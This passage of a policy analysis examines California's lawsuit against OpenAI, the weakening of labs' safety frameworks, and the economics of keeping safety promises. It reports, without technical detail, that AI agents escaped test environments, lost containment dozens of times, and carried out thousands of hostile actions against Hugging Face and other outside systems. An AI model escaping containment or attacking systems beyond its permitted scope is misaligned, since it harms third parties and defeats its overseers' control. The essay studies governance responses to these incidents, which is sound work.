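California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

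### Deception and nuisance

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state has to prove that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer relied on the statement. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own internal policies. One of his examples is the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI adopted that framework voluntarily, and the state is now using it as evidence.

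Suing a company for deception works best when its promises were precise, because a court can compare them with the company's own logs. It also depends on the company having described its safeguards, so a rival that tested just as carelessly but never described them would be harder to sue.

The second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on a promise. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that careless testing endangers anyone with a connected computer, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI could reply that a developer has to test a model's hacking ability to know what safeguards the model needs. The court would then have to separate the value of the tests from how OpenAI ran them.

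Both sides can cite earlier nuisance cases. Local governments in California sued paint makers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was poisonous. The companies settled for $305 million, but the case took 19 years. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. Bonta's case is about how OpenAI ran its own tests, so it looks more like a traditional nuisance case than either of those.

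Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also said the company's response included stronger safeguards and detailed technical and independent reports. OpenAI has a point about fairness, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also entered outside systems. But another company's failure doesn't make OpenAI's statements true, and OpenAI could more easily have foreseen a danger that every laboratory knew about.

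No court has ruled on either claim.

### What a court could order

The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $88 million. Courts have sometimes counted in ways that produce large penalties. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants because judges counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

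Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. A court would have to work out what OpenAI gained by testing carelessly. That might be little more than the money it saved by skipping monitoring, or it might include some of the income from models it finished sooner.

The injunction could matter more than the money. It would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge could then hold OpenAI in contempt for breaking commitments it had previously made only to the public.

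In 2012 Facebook settled deception charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission by accepting such an order, which was to last 20 years and required regular outside assessments of its privacy controls. When the commission found that Facebook had broken the order, the company paid $5 billion. But the outside assessor had reported that the controls were working, so even a court-backed audit can miss violations. The commission could bring a similar case against an AI developer, and the privacy group EPIC has filed a complaint with it about OpenAI (*In re OpenAI*, 2024). Under President Trump, however, the commission has worked to displace state AI laws.

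### Courts usually arrive late

OpenAI's agents were already misbehaving in May, and Bonta filed the state's lawsuit in November. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. Training had therefore been running again for over six weeks when the state sued. A trial could be years away, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models in question several times.

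An injunction partly answers this objection because it is meant to prevent the next incident. Judges can also issue temporary orders before trial. In April a plaintiff known as Jane Doe sought one in *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026). Among other things, the order would have required OpenAI to alert the police if the company had reason to believe that a particular ChatGPT user was a threat to anyone.

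A group of nonprofits has asked for far more than Bonta. In the week before his suit, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in San Francisco, also under the Unfair Competition Law, to stop the companies from developing more advanced AI, Mint reported. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits are also asking a judge to halt much of an industry based on predictions, some of them by the industry's own leaders. Bonta's request is much easier to grant because he asks for less and can cite more than 80 admitted failures.

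Courts can issue preventive orders, but a judge will usually want to see some harm first. Waiting for harm can work for cyberattacks, where a small incident may come before a large one. It would be a terrible approach to engineered pathogens, because the first incident might kill more people than any later order could save.

### Government action without continuous oversight

A suit by an attorney general is a form of binding government action. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is an elected official who can demand documents from a company and ask a court to penalise it without the company's consent. Supporters of existing law who say that society can enforce AI promises without a regulator are often relying on a government lawyer to enforce them.

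But California Attorney General Bonta's office doesn't supervise OpenAI day to day. It has no inspectors at the company, and it served its subpoena on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Bonta complains that the company has since supplied little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The suit also relies on general laws that set no standard for testing a model in advance. A judge would write one for OpenAI, and it would not bind Anthropic or Meta.

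California also has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money has helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite this incentive, but a successor might not.

An industry would struggle to win over the attorneys general of all 50 states. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers about the July breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. Florida had already sued in June, and its attorney general also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A company could end up under several court orders with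 different requirements, which is one of the industry's own complaints about state regulation.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

Bonta already had a signed safety agreement with OpenAI when he sued. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. To reorganise its business as a company that could issue ordinary shares, it needed the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object. Both can act to protect charitable assets, and they used this leverage to get safety terms that no AI statute required.

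The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, keeps the nonprofit in control of the new company, with sole power to appoint its directors. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a stricter requirement than any in the joint pledges since 2023.

A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require extra safeguards, or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, meet Bonta's office regularly and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes,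 such as a new mission or a change of control.

Delaware secured much the same terms. Under state law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Disputes under the California agreement go to San Francisco Superior Court, which is also hearing Bonta's suit. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. It names no penalty, so if OpenAI broke it, the most likely remedy would be an order to comply. Only the parties, the Attorney General and OpenAI, have an obvious right to enforce it. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, wrote to Bonta in May asking him to revisit the deal in light of new evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

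Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Since then, Kolter has testified at the Musk trial that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is evidence that this control works, although the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

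The July attack gives less reason for confidence in the committee. Its remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have examined how OpenAI was testing them, but nobody outside the company knows whether it heard about the warning signs. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The group also rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

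A breach of that rule would be hard to prove because the state would have to show what directors had in mind when they let the tests continue, or that nobody had raised the question with them. Other terms are far easier to check. For example, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, and by September it had not named one.

Neither of the two claims in Bonta's suit is for breach of the agreement. He may have preferred the Unfair Competition Law because it carries financial penalties and doesn't require him to prove what directors were thinking. The agreement could still help him, since it entitles his office to regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations.

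The attorneys general could extract these terms because OpenAI was a charity that needed something from them. They have no such leverage over Google or Meta. OpenAI reportedly plans a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner, which may give the attorneys general another chance if it involves any change that requires notice.

### Suits by people who were hurt

Anyone harmed by a company's carelessness can sue for negligence. They have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused their injury. A safety pledge can help prove the first two. If a company publicly calls a precaution necessary and then skips it, a jury may well conclude that a careful company would have taken it.

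The doctrine of negligent undertaking comes close to enforcing the promise itself. Someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if that increases the danger or if people relied on the protection. The classic example is a volunteer who starts a rescue, deters other rescuers and then walks away. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such a claim alongside ordinary negligence and product liability. A developer could reply that a stranger who had never read its safety framework couldn't have relied on it.

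These suits can be expensive when there are many of them. OpenAI faces more than 30 over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. But a plaintiff needs to show an identifiable injury and a convincing link to the model. A hacked company can usually show both, whereas the family of someone who died in a pandemic might never learn that a model had helped the person who started it.

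### Shareholders and directors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue if the offering documents contained a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. A false claim about safety testing in those documents could qualify.

But these investors can recover money for a false safety claim only if the shares fall below the offer price. Someone who sold at the $81.91 close a few days after the offering could claim at most $1.09 a share, the difference from the $83 offer price, and someone still holding shares worth about $120 has lost nothing. The federal securities regulator can act without waiting for investors to sue, but its charges against Boeing also came after people had died. In 2022 the company paid $200 million to settle charges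 that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At $120 a share, a safety charity could qualify by buying about 17,000 Anthropic shares. But it would probably lose, because the law protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment could have made it. OpenAI's rule on safety decisions is stricter because it gives directors no competing interests to balance.

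Delaware's courts are stricter with directors who do no monitoring at all. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board that never asked about escaped agents could face a similar suit. The committee that each signatory of the White House Accord is supposed to set up would help directors defend themselves, but its records could show that they knew about a problem and did nothing.

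### Leases, loans and insurance

Contracts can be much more specific than charters. A lender can tie a loan's terms to almost anything it can measure, and some companies already pay a higher interest rate if they miss an emissions target. A lender to an AI megaproject could similarly charge a higher rate when an external audit finds a safety fault, until the fault is corrected. On a $10 billion loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point would cost the borrower $25 million a year.

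Some ordinary contract terms could already have this effect. Commercial leases usually require the tenant to obey the law, so a developer that violates SB 53 might also breach its lease. Cloud companies' standard terms forbid customers to attack other people's computers and let the provider suspend those who do. But a developer that rents whole campuses can negotiate its own terms.

The companies' public descriptions of the Ohio deal mention no condition about model safety, but the 17 leases could contain one. A company that lists its shares generally has to file its most important contracts, though it may redact sensitive parts, so SB Energy's filings are a sensible place to look.

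The companies that signed a safety clause would control whether it was enforced, even if it was well drafted. If OpenAI promised its landlord, SB Energy, that it would monitor every test, SB Energy could privately waive the promise, and Hugging Face could not sue over a breach unless the contract gave outsiders that right. The two companies could solve this by naming a public body or a safety nonprofit as a beneficiary, but both would have to want an outsider to be able to interfere in their deal.

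Insurers have more reason to insist, because they pay when something goes wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy, saying the company had falsely claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, a second check on top of a password. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could likewise ask an AI developer whether its monitors run on every test, and refuse to pay for a breach if the answer turned out to be false. The developer would then have to compensate the victims itself. A company the size of OpenAI might be able to do that after a hack, but not after a catastrophe.

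## Do AI companies keep promises that become costly?

Lawsuits and insurance terms would matter much less if AI developers kept their promises anyway, and they have had more than three years to show whether they do. Besides keeping or breaking promises outright, companies have commonly done two other things. They have done what a promise literally requires while leaving out what made it useful, or they have revised it before the burdensome part applied, so they never had to choose between keeping the promise and following their plans.

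### Scores on the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) conducted the most thorough check of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers bounties to outsiders who find flaws. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

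The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum's guidance may have helped its members, but companies that already took safety seriously were probably also more likely to join.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. Only Anthropic had publicly described a programme for catching insiders who might steal weights. A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unguarded, because Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Some signatories also barely develop models of their own.

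The method could also make companies look better than they were. They averaged 92% on helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that generated neither passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. This is consistent with companies keeping their least burdensome promises first, but it is weak evidence, because the more burdensome promises were often about things that companies keep secret. The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

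The closest thing to an update is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades cover safety practices in general, so they don't show whether compliance with the White House commitments has risen or fallen. They also partly reflect companies' opinions, because one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

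### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Sixteen companies made the promise in May 2024 and four joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list current to early 2025, names 11 of the 20 as having published one, including xAI, whose framework was a draft. The list does not include the frameworks' publication dates, so one or two of the 11 may have missed the deadline. Of the other nine companies, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices, and seven, including Mistral, Zhipu and Nvidia, had not published a framework.

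Nvidia has since published a safety framework, bringing the total to 12 by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In June 2026, Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, and the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

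These companies broke a promise that would have taken little more than staff time to keep, so cost can't be the whole explanation. Nearly all of the best-known American developers, which journalists and campaigners watch most closely, published something. A less closely watched company could miss the deadline and face little criticism.

Companies that did publish frameworks often left out the most demanding parts of what they had promised. The Seoul promise called for capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. METR's review of the 12 frameworks shows that only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

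Even the fuller frameworks are vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Low scores are unsurprising in a field this young, but a framework that combined the best existing practice from each company would score 54%, so companies could do better by copying one another. All scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk the company would accept.

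### Looser wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened some of their promises. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but later said only that it "may" do so.

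Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from one of its thresholds, which had applied to a model that could substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". An outsider could at least try to measure a doubling, whereas Google DeepMind can decide for itself what counts as substantial. The company also gave itself room to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

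Neither company clearly explained these changes, even though a company that has found a real flaw in its rules can usually say what it was. They may still have learned that the old wording was impractical, and their internal precautions may have stayed the same or improved.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic explained its own revision at length. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required stricter safeguards for more capable models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. If a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

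The policy always contained an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace its history in a footnote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Several companies were training models of similar ability, so this could easily happen, and Anthropic was now promising to pause only if no rival went ahead without equivalent protection.

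On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer promises a pause. The new version has one list of what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes the protections it already had against chemical and biological misuse. Several harder measures are now only on the second list, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights. Anthropic used to set strict safeguards and allow itself to relax them if rivals were careless, but it now sets looser ones and will tighten them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

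Anthropic also removed an early warning point for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Reaching it does not require Anthropic to make such a case.

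In return, Anthropic promised to publish more information. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally and explaining why it decided to proceed. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and grade its own progress towards them. Outside experts will review the Risk Reports only in certain circumstances, which did not apply to any model Anthropic had at the time.

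Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models arrived before the trial ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

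These reasons came from a fear of falling behind less careful rivals. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that halting its own training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. The change came on the same day as the Pentagon's ultimatum over Claude, but *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) found no clear link between them. A direct link seems unlikely, because the Pentagon objected to limits on military use, and Anthropic kept those limits.

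Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, because it will no longer face the scandal of breaking a promise to pause. They also say that Anthropic let people believe the old promise was firmer than it was. Other companies might now use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing more in return. And if the problem is that no developer can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation.

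They argue in Anthropic's defence that it had no good way to keep the promise. It could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the danger of its own model. They prefer a third option, which was to admit that it was unlikely to pause and explain why. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it had already put in place.

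This is a persuasive defence of Anthropic's honesty in 2026, but a weaker defence of the original promise. Williams and Freund say they had already thought a pause was unlikely. If they were right, people who joined the company or trusted it because of that promise were relying on a pause that would probably never have happened.

Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it revised its promise before the burdensome part applied rather than breaking it. The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Its reviewers complained of shifting standards.

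### Costly promises that companies kept

The old policy had already worked once. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards as a precaution, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. These safeguards include software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better screening than it otherwise would have. It also says the cost was reasonable, so this episode doesn't show what the company would have done if the safeguards had threatened its business.

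Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes closer to showing that the company does not give up every promise once it becomes expensive. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use even though it estimated that the government's retaliation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of risk. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for the hacking ability of an unreleased model, Astra. It said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

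Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The company isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

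On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model, starting with businesses so they could fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

This is the best example so far of a developer keeping a costly safety promise, though it has weaknesses. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. The Financial Times had reported that the company had dissolved the team that assessed severe risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said specialists in each risk now reported to its head of safety. By the end of September, OpenAI had halted training again because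 a model had escaped its test environment, so the August improvements had not been enough.

OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to its framework. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and a second such attack would have been disastrous for the company, so it might have paused even if it had never promised to. Anthropic's actions earlier in the year also suggest that a company may act carefully for reasons other than its promises. It restricted the release of Mythos, its powerful hacking model, a few weeks after its new policy dropped all mention of cyber operations.

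Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but its own models had also entered outside systems during tests.

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest documented example of a company keeping the Seoul promise to withhold a model it can't make safe. But OpenAI soon released a successor, GPT-6.2, so it kept its place among the leading developers.

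### Why companies revise more than they break

OpenAI appears to have broken an earlier promise. In July 2023 the company said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI could say that other teams continued the research and that the four years aren't over, but it has never shown that it supplied the promised share.

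The public record shows few outright breaches of promises that became costly, perhaps partly because breaches are hard to detect. Nobody outside OpenAI could count the chips its researchers received, whereas anyone can compare two versions of a published framework. The record is also short and comes largely from the companies' own accounts. Still, it suggests that developers will accept a delay of a few weeks, or safeguards at a cost they consider reasonable. Several weakened their promises of longer pauses before those promises could require them to stop.

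A developer whose promise becomes hard to keep can keep it anyway, break it, revise it or, if the wording is unclear, interpret it narrowly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer will be tempted to choose whichever option harms it least. Breaking the promise can lead to a lawsuit, like the one OpenAI has faced in California, while revising it early brings a few days of bad press. Raising the penalties for breaches, as SB 53 does, may therefore lead companies to revise their promises sooner instead of keeping them.

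Developers could make their safety frameworks harder to revise without ruling out revision. A company could promise that any loosening of its framework will apply only to models it has not yet begun to train, while any tightening will apply at once. The company could still correct a rule that proved foolish, but it could not relax a threshold to accommodate a model in training that was about to cross it. It would also have to promise not to revise this limit on loosening.

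## Do competition and long-term financing make promises break?

A developer that promised never to loosen its safety rules for a model already in training would still have to compete with developers that had promised nothing. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because it feared falling behind such rivals. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each one does better by leaving the care to others.

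### Two developers and one safeguard

Suppose developers A and B are each about to release a model, and each has promised to finish a costly safeguard before release. The table gives invented profits, in billions of dollars, for each combination of choices.

| | B keeps its promise | B skips the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| A skips the safeguard | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

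A developer that skips the safety work it promised while its rival does that work gets to market first and takes most of the customers. If both skip it, neither gets a lead, and accidents cost them both money.

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by skipping (8 instead of 6 if B doesn't skip, 3 instead of 1 if B does). B is in the same position, so both skip and earn 3 each, although they could have earned 6 each if neither had skipped. This can happen even if neither is reckless or dishonest. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause such a "race to the bottom".

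A penalty of more than 2 for skipping, or an equivalent reward for keeping the promise, would make keeping it the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic gets such a reward when it recruits. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is his own account, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is also "very real".

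A could also promise to use the safeguard only as long as B does. B can then no longer earn 8, and has to choose between 6 and 3. This works only if A can check what B is doing and respond before B profits from cheating. One developer also has to move first, or both could wait forever. Anthropic has made a similar conditional promise, to tighten its safeguards if rivals tighten theirs, but Williams and Freund report that it applies only if the company has strong evidence of a rival's better safeguard and can match it at a comparable cost. Anthropic may struggle to get that evidence, since companies keep many safeguards secret.

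Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose A and B face the same choice with every new generation of models, and each keeps its promise until the other skips, then skips in every later round. Whichever skips first gains 2 once but loses 3 in every later round. If *d* is the chance that each round leads to another, it can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) later rounds. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as skipping when 3*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2, which requires *d* to be at least 40%.

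Frontier developers have already been through many rounds of competition, but they may not expect many more. Amodei thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. A developer that believed the next model could give it a permanent lead would care little about later retaliation. Retaliation also puts everyone else in more danger, because one developer punishes another's carelessness by becoming careless itself.

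*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which companies race and a careless company can ruin itself. Careful work moves a company forward by 1 step per round and careless work by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. A company always gains more within a round from careless work, but doing it adds to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end. Real developers have less reason to be careful than these players if their accidents mostly hurt other people.

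### When a fine is large enough

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). A company that weighs only money will keep a promise if *pF* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of keeping the promise. The same condition applies to a club that expels cheats, except that the penalty is lost membership instead of a fine.

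Keeping a promise could delay a new model by a month. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, using 4.5 gigawatts. That is about $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt, or $1.1 billion a month. Anthropic pays on a similar scale. It will owe about $3.1 billion a month for all the computing it rents from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

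This rent is a rough guide to what a month's use of the site is worth, because a company would not normally rent a site that it expected to earn less than the rent. The developer owes the rent with or without a delay, so the cost of a delay is the value of the use it loses. It doesn't lose all of that value, since the site's chips can go on serving older models. If that recovers three-quarters of the value, a month's delay costs about $275 million.

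The three-quarters figure is an assumption. In its favour, Anthropic has more customer demand than computing power, and less than a third of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Chips that stopped training could therefore be used to serve paying customers. But customers want recent models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The estimate also assumes that customers don't leave for good, and that a month's use of the site is worth no more than its rent. Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, so a month's use may be worth about twice the rent.

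The next table compares this cost with the maximum penalties in the three main laws. The EU figure assumes annual revenue of $50 billion, about what Anthropic will take in during 2026 if its fourth quarter matches its third. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What it takes to deter a breach that saves $275 million | What it takes if the site would stand idle, at $1.1 billion |
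|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 275 violations, all punished | About 1,100 violations, all punished |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | About 93 violations, all punished | About 368 violations, all punished |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | An 18% chance of punishment | A 73% chance of punishment |

Neither state's penalties would be large enough on their own to deter a company from breaking a promise to wait, unless a court counted one decision as hundreds of violations. The EU's could be, but only if the Commission imposed a fine close to the maximum. The fines also don't grow with the size of the project. A developer that delayed a model across five gigawatts of capacity would lose almost $1.4 billion, nearly as much as the largest EU fine.

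These figures leave out the Commission's power to order a model off the European market, which could cost a company far more than a fine. They also leave out the lawsuits a breach could lead to, like California's against OpenAI. And companies consider more than money, or Anthropic would probably have given in to the Pentagon. The state laws look better suited to making companies publish documents, which costs them little, than to making them wait.

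### Rent that falls due during a pause

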